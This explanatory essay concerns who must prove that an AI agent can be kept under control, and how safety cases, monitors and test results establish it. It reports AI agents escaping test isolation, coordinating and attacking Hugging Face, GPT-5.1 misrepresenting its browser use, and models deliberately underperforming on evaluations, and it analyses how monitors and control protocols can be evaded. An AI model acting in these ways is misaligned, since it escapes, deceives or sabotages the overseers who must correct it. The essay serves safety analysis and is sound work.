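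If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the civil standard. That suits the gearbox case, because wrongly making the garage pay $2,000 is about as bad as wrongly leaving the driver with the bill. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Taken literally, this means convicting only when the chance of guilt is above 10 in 11, or about 91%. The company's limit of 0.1% makes sense if losing control would be 999 times as bad as needlessly going without the agent for a year. If going without it for a year would cost $1 million, the limit implies that losing control would be as bad as losing about $1 billion.

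By the same arithmetic, requiring critics to prove that disaster is more likely than not implies that a loss of control is no worse than a year's delay. Few people who want this rule would say that. If they have another reason for wanting it, such as distrust of everybody's estimate of *p*, they should state it.

### Why the developer might have to prove safety

The company creates the risk by deciding to run the agent, and most of the people who would suffer from an escape had no say. It also has the model, the training records and the logs, which outsiders can see only if it lets them. It expects to make money, some of which could pay for the tests. The company's control over the evidence seems to matter most, because a critic without access can hardly show anything about the agent until it has done damage in public.

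American drug law shows how much the default outcome matters. Under a 1938 law, a manufacturer had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling after 60 days if the Food and Drug Administration raised no objection. In 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, found the evidence weak and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, Merrell still couldn't sell it in the United States. Kelsey could not have shown in 1960 that thalidomide harmed unborn children, but she only had to say that Merrell hadn't shown it was safe. In 1962 Congress changed the default so that a new drug stays off the market until the agency approves it.

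For industrial chemicals already on the market, the United States did the reverse. A 1976 law let the Environmental Protection Agency restrict a chemical only if the agency could show an unreasonable risk. The agency spent about ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos. In 1991 a federal court overturned most of the ban because the agency hadn't justified it well enough, although asbestos was by then well known to cause cancer.

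Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must show regulators that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, which usually means about one in a billion per hour of flight. The coding agent needs the same rate per session. Manufacturers make their case by combining the known failure rates of parts with an analysis of how they fail together, rather than by flying a billion test hours.

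OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines from September 28, 2026, calls for AI developers to write safety cases as the aviation and nuclear power industries do. The company acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". The comparison is good support for placing the burden of proof on the developer, but much weaker support for the view that a developer could meet it, since nobody has failure rates for the parts of a language model.

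Safety engineers would find it slightly odd to ask who has the burden of showing that a system is safe. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes safety assurance as the process by which designers convince themselves and other stakeholders that their system is acceptably safe. The process runs from the start of development until the system is decommissioned. On that account, meeting the burden is part of the developer's job throughout the system's life.

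### Affirmative safety, and what California did with it

In *Affirmative Safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer and colleagues turned this into a proposal for AI. Companies developing high-risk systems would have to make a positive case that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. The evidence could cover the model's behavior, internals and training, as well as the company's security and ability to respond to emergencies. It is important that the regulator sets the thresholds, because a company that has the burden of proof but picks its own standard can always choose one it meets.

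That same year, California considered a similar law, Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It originally asked developers of the largest models to decide before training whether they could make a "positive safety determination". A developer could make one only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. A developer that couldn't do this could still train the model, but had to take further precautions, including being able to shut it down completely. The bill therefore required more safeguards by default, and developers who were unsure didn't have to either give up training the model or falsely certify it.

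The determination concerned what a model could do, so it was what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument. It would have exempted a weak model from the shutdown requirement, but it wouldn't have shown that anyone could control a strong one.

Legislators renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and dropped it within the year. The version they passed in August asked developers to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm, so the state's attorney general would have had to show in court that a developer had been careless. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting, among other things, that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they would be used in risky settings. Under Senate Bill 53, which he signed a year later, developers must publish their safety frameworks but don't need to establish that a model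 is safe before they release it.

### Why the critics might have to prove danger

The usual argument for placing the burden of proof on people who predict uncontrollable AI is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Software that escapes its owners and can't be stopped sounds like fiction, the argument goes, so they should have to show that it will happen.

Under Bayes' rule, an extraordinary claim starts with low odds, so it needs a large likelihood ratio to become believable. The assessors began with odds of 1 to 9 that the agent is uncontrollable. A critic needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 to bring those to even odds. The company has to bring them down to 1 to 999, which takes a ratio of 1/111. So from the assessors' starting point, the company is making the more extraordinary claim and needs evidence about twelve times as strong. Someone who started from odds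 of 1 in a million would already accept the safety claim. Extraordinary claims do need stronger evidence, but which side is making one depends on the prior, and the two sides disagree about the prior.

People prove limited negatives all the time. A plumber, for example, can show that a pipe doesn't leak at a given pressure. The objection that a company can't show its agent will never escape, because nobody can prove a negative, is therefore wrong if taken literally. The company has to show only that one agent, on one network, has at most a 0.1% chance of escaping in one year. But if the agent might look for weak points, which a pipe doesn't do, the company has to rule out routes that its engineers haven't thought of. Some researchers argue that no such proof is possible for very capable systems.

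Even then it isn't clear that the difficulty should count in the developer's favour. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes Sean Heelan's comment on OpenAI's training after its agents had broken out of their test environments. Heelan thinks a company should train such models only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems, and that any difficulty in giving this guarantee is the company's problem. thezvi is a little more lenient, and thinks some expected interference may be acceptable if OpenAI could easily pay for the possible damage and does pay, but not if the damage has no upper limit. This seems a sensible place to draw the line. A company that can compensate everyone it harms doesn't need to prove much beforehand, because it has to pay for its own mistakes, but this argument fails for harms that nobody could compensate.

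The argument from delay is better. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports on an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. He considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because the benefits are great. He announced in the essay, on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that supports nuclear power, has made a related complaint for years. It argues that regulators counted the deaths a reactor might cause but not those it would prevent, and that their licensing rules made reactors so slow and expensive to build that utilities went on burning coal, which kills far more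 people.

This is a mistake, and the formula for the standard avoids it by including the cost of delay. If going without the agent for a year would cost $10 million instead of $1 million, the highest acceptable risk rises from 0.1% to about 1%, but the agent still fails at 5%. For it to pass, the company would have to put the cost of a year's delay above $50 million, or the harm from losing control far below $1 billion. Such figures may be right for a medicine that saves lives, but a company with programmers who can do the work would have trouble defending them.

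The argument from delay also shows that developers who bear the burden of proof need some protection. If critics can always ask for one more test, a developer can never know when it has done enough. An aircraft maker at least knows before it starts what numerical target it has to reach.

### Who has to show what under current rules

OpenAI adopted a small but strict burden of proof in the summer of 2026. In July its agents had broken out of a test and attacked the AI model host Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company then expanded its monitoring of model activity. When an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they are still unsure, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring adds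 an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses, even when nothing is paused.

OpenAI's September guidelines apply the same thinking to whole training runs. They concern reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and getting rewards for success. OpenAI thinks companies should have to document the safety of any such run at the frontier before continuing it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, explains the procedure. After the training team has written its argument, someone else looks for flaws in it, independently assesses the risk and writes a dissent report, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. If an important alert goes unanswered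 past its deadline, the run pauses automatically.

The dissent report is a good idea because it gives critics a burden they can meet. The dissenter works with the company's own evidence and needs only to find a specific weakness, after which the training team has to do the persuading. Individual vetoes are cruder. Suppose each of three reviewers would independently approve 30% of bad cases. Only 2.7% would get past all three. But if each also rejects 10% of the good ones, the company will stop about 27% of the runs that were fine. The reviewers' independence is also doubtful, since all three are senior managers at the same firm with the same competitors. For roughly this reason, thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff.

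OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, but people at the same company decide whether they have met it.

Under European rules, the argument at least goes to someone outside the company. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Before releasing a model, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It also promises not to go ahead unless it has judged the risks acceptable, but it writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The company therefore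 bears the burden of production and has much of the say over the standard. If European officials think the company is wrong, some of the burden moves to them, because the AI Act lets the Commission ask for further safeguards when its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

Another problem is that the company runs the coding agent only on its own network. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the European and Californian laws, applies its risk process to models OpenAI has released. It includes internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting round its oversight. That exception would cover the coding agent if it were OpenAI's.

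In October 2026 Politico reported on a draft American bill, pitched by Anthropic to members of Congress, that splits the burdens differently. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says developers would have to test their models, publish the results and let independent evaluators assess them. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could not halt the model itself and would have to take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that no other federal agency could halt the model on its own either. The developer would therefore have to produce much of the evidence, but the model would stay in use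 unless the government persuaded the judge.

The government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not act against a model likely to kill only a few people. It probably could not act against the coding agent either, because a 5% chance spread over a year is hard to call imminent, and an agent that copies itself to outside servers might not do $1 billion in damage.

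The standard of proof might be less of an obstacle than it sounds. If the judge applied the ordinary civil standard, the government would have to show that a risk probably exists, which is much easier than showing that the disaster itself is probable. A court could be quite sure that there is a 5% risk. Much would depend on how large a chance the judge would count as a risk, and on how the judge read the word "imminent".

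A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put more of the burden of persuasion on developers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that it was awaiting a committee hearing. The bill would require developers to write plans for severe risks and submit to review by independent verification organisations. Fathom (2026), a group that campaigns for this kind of verification, says the bill holds developers and verifiers to the same standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and lets the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves poor. But Fathom wants the government to have more power to act before a catastrophe is imminent. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher quoted by CNA, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

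Six weeks after Politico's report, the industry's public position had moved towards placing the burden of proof on developers. According to WPXI, Amodei called in a November essay for blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. If nobody provides evidence either way, a model stays blocked under that rule but stays in use under his company's draft bill.

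OpenAI made a similar proposal on the same day, in a post that Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) attributes to Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president. The post, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes that progress past each of a series of capability thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can monitor their models. The post doesn't give a value for any threshold, define "sufficient", or name anyone to judge. Monitoring is also only part of control, since overseers who can see everything an agent does may still be unable to stop it.

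### A burden that nobody knows how to meet

Some people who worry about AI object to all this. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against requiring a convincing safety argument before each deployment. Westover's reason is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover therefore expects the arguments to rest on unprincipled judgments, auditors to be under great pressure to accept them, and companies to carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Westover also thinks that a check at deployment comes too late. A driver heading for a cliff should brake before the edge, even if she knows exactly where it is, because the brakes may be weaker than she thinks.

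Westover prefers rules that don't depend on proving anything about a particular model, such as a ban on using any model for AI research until it is six months old. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face and various embarrassing security failures are already enough evidence that developing AI at full speed is unsafe. Such a rule is easy to check and hard to argue around, but it treats harmless and dangerous models alike and gives a company no reason to find out which kind it has.

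Westover admits that demanding safety cases might have the opposite fault and hold models back for too long, which could let an adversary get ahead. Both faults are possible because an auditor who can't assess a case has to decide on some other basis. A cautious auditor will reject every case, and one whose fees depend on the industry's goodwill will probably accept most of them. A numerical limit such as 0.1% leaves less room for this than words like "sufficient" and "adequate". But the developer writes the case, and the auditor can apply the limit only if the case makes clear how much the developer doesn't know.

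## Writing the safety case so that the unknowns show

A safety case starts with a top claim, which the developer wants others to accept. Under it are narrower subclaims that together are meant to establish it, and each subclaim rests on evidence such as test results and records. The developer connects these levels with arguments for why the evidence supports each subclaim and why the subclaims add up to the top claim. The developer also lists its assumptions, meaning whatever it relies on without proving. Engineers usually draw all this as a tree of labelled boxes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry of 1965.

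It is easy to leave out the arguments that connect the evidence to the safety claim. Suppose a school says its minibus is safe because the brakes passed a test in May. Even if the test was sound, the school still has to explain why the brakes will work in December and why only the brakes matter. Anyone who tries to write this explanation will soon notice that nobody has checked other parts, such as the tyres.

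In aviation, overlooked hazards have done more damage than faulty tests. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that before engineers finish the safety case for a system such as an autopilot, they check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard and later verify that the finished system meets those requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure of verification. The accidents came from requirements that had missed or underrated a hazard, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

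### A small case for the coding agent

The company's top claim is still that, over a year and 1,000,000 sessions on its own network, there is at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent does something its overseers can neither stop nor reverse. The system includes the agent, the monitoring software and the staff on shift. A short version of the case might look like this:

| Part of the case | What the company writes | What it doesn't know |
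|---|---|---|
| Subclaim 1 | The monitor records everything the agent does. | Whether some tool lets the agent act without leaving a record |
| Subclaim 2 | The monitor flags attempts to get round the controls. It missed none of the attempts that engineers staged. | Whether a real attempt would look like the staged ones |
| Subclaim 3 | Staff respond to alerts in time. They passed every drill. | How they will respond after months of false alarms |
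| Subclaim 4 | The shutdown command stops every session. | Whether it stops an agent that is trying to avoid it |
| Subclaim 5 | No session can reach another session or an outside server. | Whether the engineers found every connection |
| Joining argument | If all five subclaims hold, the overseers can stop or reverse whatever the agent does. | Whether irreversible harm could happen in some other way |
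| Assumption | The model, its tools and its permissions stay the same all year. | What the supplier's next update will change |

An engineer could settle some of these unknowns in an afternoon, for example by going through the list of tools. Others may stay open however hard the company works. An unforeseen hazard would enter at the joining argument, so a case that omits that row hides the kind of mistake that caused the aircraft accidents.

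The table also shows how reliable the safeguards must be. The chance that at least one subclaim fails is never more than the sum of their individual chances of failing, even if the failures are linked. If the company assumes that the agent will try to escape, it can therefore meet its limit by showing that each of the five subclaims has at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing during the year. A few drills can't show that tired staff are that reliable, so the company will probably also have to argue that the agent is unlikely to try, which takes a different kind of argument.

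### Four kinds of argument

A developer can argue that its system couldn't cause the harm at all (inability), couldn't do so under its restrictions (control), or wouldn't do so (trustworthiness). Clymer and colleagues add a fourth argument, deference, which relies on an AI adviser's judgment that the system is safe.

To argue that a system is unable to cause a given harm, a developer has to know the limits of what it can do. A red team, a group that thinks like an attacker, lists ways the system could cause the harm and designs harmless stand-in tasks that the system would have to master first. The developer then trains the system on examples of those tasks, to bring out any hidden ability, and shows that it still fails. If this works, the argument doesn't depend on what the system would do with more ability or on whether the safeguards are any good. But users may later find better tools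 for the system, so the developer also needs a wide margin between what it can do and what would be dangerous. This margin shrinks as systems become more capable. Clymer and colleagues think that a system able to do half of a large economy's cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. The coding agent already has little margin, since the company wants it because it can write and run programs on a network.

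A control argument allows for a hostile system that does its best to get past the safeguards, so the developer can leave the system's motives unknown. The developer has to know which restrictions are in force, that nobody can steal the model and run it without them, and that a good red team playing the system's part can't get past them. If another model does the monitoring, the developer also needs a reason to trust that model.

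Clymer and colleagues give a rough formula for a developer that shuts everything down as soon as it catches an attempt. If *s* is the chance that one attempt succeeds and *c* the chance that the developer catches it, then

chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one = *s* / (*s* + *c*)

Against an agent that keeps trying, the company can meet its limit of 1 in 1,000 only if *c* is at least 999 times *s*. If it catches half of all attempts, no more than about 1 in 2,000 can succeed. The formula treats attempts as independent, which may understate the risk, because an agent that gets away with a failed attempt may learn from it. More capable systems weaken control arguments because they may think of plans that the red team missed, and because people can't easily check the systems' work.

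To argue that a system is trustworthy, the developer has to know that its good behaviour will continue in real use, but not how much damage it could do. A system that is waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave acts just like an honest one until the opportunity comes. Clymer and colleagues suggest making the problem smaller by having several AI systems check one another. One system misbehaving alone is then unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so the developer can concentrate on reasons they might all fail together, such as similar training data or a shared willingness to wait. For advanced systems, they expect that ruling out this kind of waiting will take fundamental research. Greater capability also makes trustworthiness harder to establish, because once a system does work that people can't grade, its record of good behaviour no longer covers the work that matters most.

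Deference requires the least understanding of the system, because people can leave that entirely to the AI adviser. They do need a trustworthiness argument showing that the adviser's judgment is at least as good as a human expert's and that it reports this judgment honestly. Clymer and colleagues think deference could work even for systems far beyond human understanding. That seems optimistic unless people establish the adviser's honesty while they can still check its answers. The adviser and the system may also share the same fault if they come from similar training.

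Clymer and colleagues rated safety arguments on whether they are usable soon, give strong confidence and hold up for very powerful systems. No argument got full marks on all three. They expect developers to rely first on arguments from inability, then control, then trustworthiness, and finally deference as AI improves. If they are right, safety cases will depend less and less on what a system can do, which developers can test fairly well, and more on what it will choose to do.

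### Doubts that somebody can check

A defeater is a specific reason why an argument or a piece of evidence in the case may fail to support its conclusion. If a reviewer writes "nobody really understands these models" beside the company's table, the doubt applies equally to every row, and the company can do little to address it. A more useful comment would be that one engineer staged all the attempts in subclaim 2, so the monitor may detect only attempts made in his style. The company can then ask other people to stage some. If the monitor misses any of these, the subclaim is false as written. If it catches them all, the company can record why it is no longer much concerned about that doubt.

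Some defeaters show that a claim is false, as when an engineer finds an action that the monitor never recorded. Others only remove the evidence for it, as when the company discovers that it tested the monitor on last year's software. The monitor may still work on the current software.

Bloomfield and Rushby developed a method called Assurance 2.0 that centres on such doubts. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that the aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. If the safety case's writers can't remove a defeater, they have to assess the risk it leaves, tell the people affected by the decision, and get somebody to accept it. This is stricter than listing limitations at the end, because a limitation that nobody has accepted counts as unfinished work.

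General doubt is sometimes reasonable, since the worst hazard may be one that nobody has imagined. In the company's safety case, it belongs with the joining argument, where the company can at least partly investigate it. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers draw up their own list of ways the system could cause harm and compare it with the developer's. Suppose the company and the reviewers independently list 20 hazards each, and 16 appear on both lists. The reviewers have found 80% of the company's list, so they may have found about 80% of all hazards, which would make 25 in total. The two teams have found 24 between them, so about one is missing. If only 5 hazards had appeared on both lists, the same reasoning would give a total of 80, with 45 missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, but here the method probably underestimates the total, because engineers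 with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

### Which subclaim failed in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

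In the terms of the coding agent's table, both halves of subclaim 5 had failed, because the agents could reach one another and an outside company. Any argument that this test was harmless had to rely on isolation, since letting agents practise attacks is reasonable only if they can't attack anybody real. Estimates of what the agents could do would also have depended on isolation, because 1,200 isolated agents amount to many separate tries by one agent, while agents that share their findings are more like a large team. We can learn little about such a team by testing one agent alone, however carefully.

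The doubt had been published beforehand and was specific enough for an engineer to investigate. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues had asked developers to assess separately the risk from AI systems acting together, partly because a group can pool what its members learn. In April 2026 Barrett and colleagues warned that incomplete isolation could let an agent under test affect real systems. They added that copies of a model might coordinate if they could communicate, and that this ability "may or may not currently exist". They were writing about Google DeepMind, but the doubt applied equally to OpenAI.

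The company would do better to keep isolation as a subclaim and look for connections that its engineers missed. Isolation is easy to treat as an assumption because it seems to describe the test rather than the agents, but an assumption needs no supporting evidence, so nobody may be responsible for checking it.

### What reviewers found in a DeepMind safety case

DeepMind's 2025 safety case argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. According to DeepMind, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness to do so. DeepMind ran five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Gemini did poorly, and DeepMind concluded that it lacked at least one of the two.

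Barrett and colleagues reviewed the case with a team of six, who spent about four person-months on it. Each member first read it alone and wrote down any doubts, so that they wouldn't repeat one another. The team then checked every step for defeaters, worked out for itself how severe harm could happen, and wrote three counter-cases. These were structured arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, not that Gemini was dangerous.

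The top claim itself had several problems. In DeepMind's diagram, it was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the argument beneath covered only scheming. DeepMind also never defined severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply a definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant one research laboratory or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. Their sketch of the system that Google staff would actually use had eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. According to Barrett and colleagues, DeepMind's evaluations tested only one of these, the language model.

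DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need exceptional stealth, on the grounds that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers found no real evidence for this in the case, and gave counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent mistaken orders for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The Knight example is weaker, because the loss was less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both were also accidents, while DeepMind was concerned with deliberate sabotage. But the CrowdStrike update got past ordinary checks and caused enormous damage, and a deliberate change might look no different to the person approving it.

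The tests provided less evidence than their number suggested. Nine of the eleven awareness tests had the same form, in which the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. Barrett and colleagues counted about three distinct tests in all, and thought that only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. They judged the evidence moderate for the claim that Gemini did badly on these tasks and weak for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. They gave these grades in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective.

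DeepMind's argument requires Gemini to lack only one of the two abilities, but this could give a smaller safety margin than it seems to, because a model that deliberately did badly in tests would spoil both sets of results. If there were a 10% chance of being wrong about each ability, and the errors were independent, the chance of being wrong about both would be 1%. But if there were a 5% chance that the model deliberately did badly, and it had both abilities whenever this happened, the chance of being wrong about both would be at least 5%. DeepMind acknowledged the possibility but, according to the reviewers, gave no argument for ruling it out. It also listed many other defeaters, such as AI systems working faster than people can oversee them, but didn't estimate the risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

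The review also has limits. The reviewers set out to show that the system wasn't safe to deploy, and one of them, Bloomfield, helped develop the method they used. They judged the case as support for a release decision, though they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. If it was only research, some of their demands were too strict. Even so, a reader can see without any special method that nobody has defined severe harm. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the case and found it more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model, so other justifications may well have worse gaps that are harder to find.

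### What established safety engineering would add

We would expect gaps like these if Feakins and colleagues are right about how AI researchers borrowed the safety case. They point out that those researchers, including Clymer and colleagues, justify using safety cases by the method's record in dangerous industries. But engineers in those industries work on the case throughout the system's life, so the decisions they make to reduce risks become part of the evidence. AI researchers have mostly written about a finished model and whether testers can find anything wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues argue that an airliner is safe to fly because of the choices its engineers made while developing it, and not just because the test planes didn't crash.

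They also find mistakes in how AI researchers construct their cases. One published template links evidence directly to a claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues found the same fault in DeepMind's case.

As a case study, Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case whose top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They consider two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, where a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, they set out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence under each.

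The weapons example shows how the risk left by one step passes to the next. The training data contain relevant science, and developers can't remove all of it. They therefore use human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but this works imperfectly and can make the model more inclined to flatter its users. They then add a method that teaches the model to reason about safety rules before answering. A named person, the risk owner, has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

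This makes the unknowns easier to see than a list of passed tests would. But Feakins and colleagues based the sketch on published research, not a particular product, so they didn't have to show that the remaining risk was small enough. They mention work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that reduced the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the remaining risk. If the coding agent schemed in 1% of its sessions, that would be 10,000 sessions a year.

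The complaint about timing is probably easier to fix. In its September guidelines, OpenAI already asks for a safety case before a company continues a major training run, and Clymer and colleagues wanted auditors to keep checking a case after deployment and to withdraw approval if it no longer held. Knowing which hazards to list is harder. Bloomfield and Rushby, who would like AI developers to learn from aviation, accept that the traditional process is difficult to apply to general-purpose models, because their makers don't know where people will use them and don't understand in detail how they work.

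### Arguing for a fixed conclusion

The coding company has to write "at most 1 in 1,000" at the top of its case before it knows whether this is true. Its staff then spend months looking for evidence to support the claim, and may stop noticing evidence that doesn't fit. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted by Feakins and colleagues, thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" for AI developers and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

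Assuming that a system is safe has weakened safety cases outside AI. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found that the safety case, finished the year before, should have identified the fire risk. It didn't, partly because the people working on it already assumed the aircraft was safe. He proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", in which the writers look for ways the system could fail.

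Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts write a risk case alongside the developer's safety case, an arrangement they compare to putting the AI system "on trial". They want regulators to make sure that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the British Ministry of Defence has already considered risk cases and rejected them. They don't give the ministry's reasons, so it is hard to know how much this should count against the idea. An opposing document still seems useful, and OpenAI's dissent reports and the counter-cases against DeepMind serve much the same purpose.

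Feakins and colleagues reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. That describes good practice fairly, but the Nimrod had a safety case too, written by people in an industry with decades of experience. People who intend to follow a good process still have an incentive to conclude that the system is safe.

The company could reduce that incentive by initially leaving the risk figure in the top claim blank. Its staff would work out the lowest risk that the evidence supports, fill that in, and only then compare it with the limit. They would still know which figure their managers hoped for, but they could report a worse one without abandoning the whole case. For the coding agent, the figure would depend heavily on subclaim 2, where the monitor caught every staged attempt. It would therefore depend on how likely a bad monitor would have been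 to pass the same tests.

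## Working out what a clean test result is worth

Suppose the company's engineers staged 20 attempts to get round the controls, and the monitor flagged every one. A monitor that misses half of all attempts would have about one chance in a million of flagging all 20, while one that misses one attempt in ten would do so 12% of the time. The drill therefore all but rules out a monitor that misses half of all attempts, but it leaves a real possibility that the monitor misses one in ten.

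The same reasoning applies to tests of the agent itself. A clean result means that testers looked for a failure and found none. Whether that absence of evidence is evidence of absence depends on how good the search was. Opening the fridge and seeing no milk is excellent evidence that there isn't any, while looking out of an upstairs window and seeing no contact lens on the lawn is almost no evidence that there isn't one there.

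### Detection probability

The detection probability of a test, *d*, is the chance that it would have exposed a failure of control if the system were prone to one. An uncontrollable agent passes with probability 1 − *d*. If a controllable agent always passes, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is also 1 − *d*, and Bayes' rule gives:

odds that the agent is uncontrollable = odds before × (1 − *d*)

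The assessors started from a 10% chance that the agent was uncontrollable, or odds of 1 to 9. If the test has a 90% probability of detecting an uncontrollable agent, a clean result lowers the odds to 1 to 90, a chance of about 1.1%. If the probability is 50%, the odds fall to 1 to 18, or about 5.3%. If it is zero, the chance stays at 10%, the only case in which the saying is strictly true. If the test sometimes fails a controllable agent, a clean result lowers the odds a little less.

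If an uncontrollable agent is certain to cause the disaster within the year, the company has to reduce the probability that its agent is uncontrollable from 10% to 0.1%. A single clean test result could do that only if the test had at least a 99.1% chance of detecting an uncontrollable agent.

Testers can estimate the detection probability by checking whether their test finds a failure they already know about. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their method takes users' real conversations with an older model, has the new model write the next reply, and searches the replies for misbehaviour. They ran it on GPT-5.1, which had a habit they call calculator hacking, where it used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had looked something up. The search would have found this before release.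 They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. A search that finds a common bad habit might still miss a rare attempt to escape, so the coding company should plant the best-hidden flaws its engineers can devise.

### Repeating the same test

If one clean result halves the odds, ten clean runs of the same test divide them by 1,024 only if each run is as likely as the first to catch a problem that the earlier runs missed.

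| Detection probability | After one clean test | After two, if the second is independent | After two, if both have the same blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.11% | 1.1% |

The last column assumes that the test always catches some kinds of uncontrollable agent and never catches the others. Most real tests fall somewhere in between. Suppose 20% of uncontrollable agents are of a kind that the test can't catch, and each run catches half of the rest. One clean run lowers the chance that the agent is uncontrollable from 10% to about 6.3%, and ten lower it to 2.2%. A thousand more would still leave it at 2.2%. For the company to reach 0.1% by repetition alone, the kinds that the test can't catch would have to make up less than 1% of uncontrollable agents.

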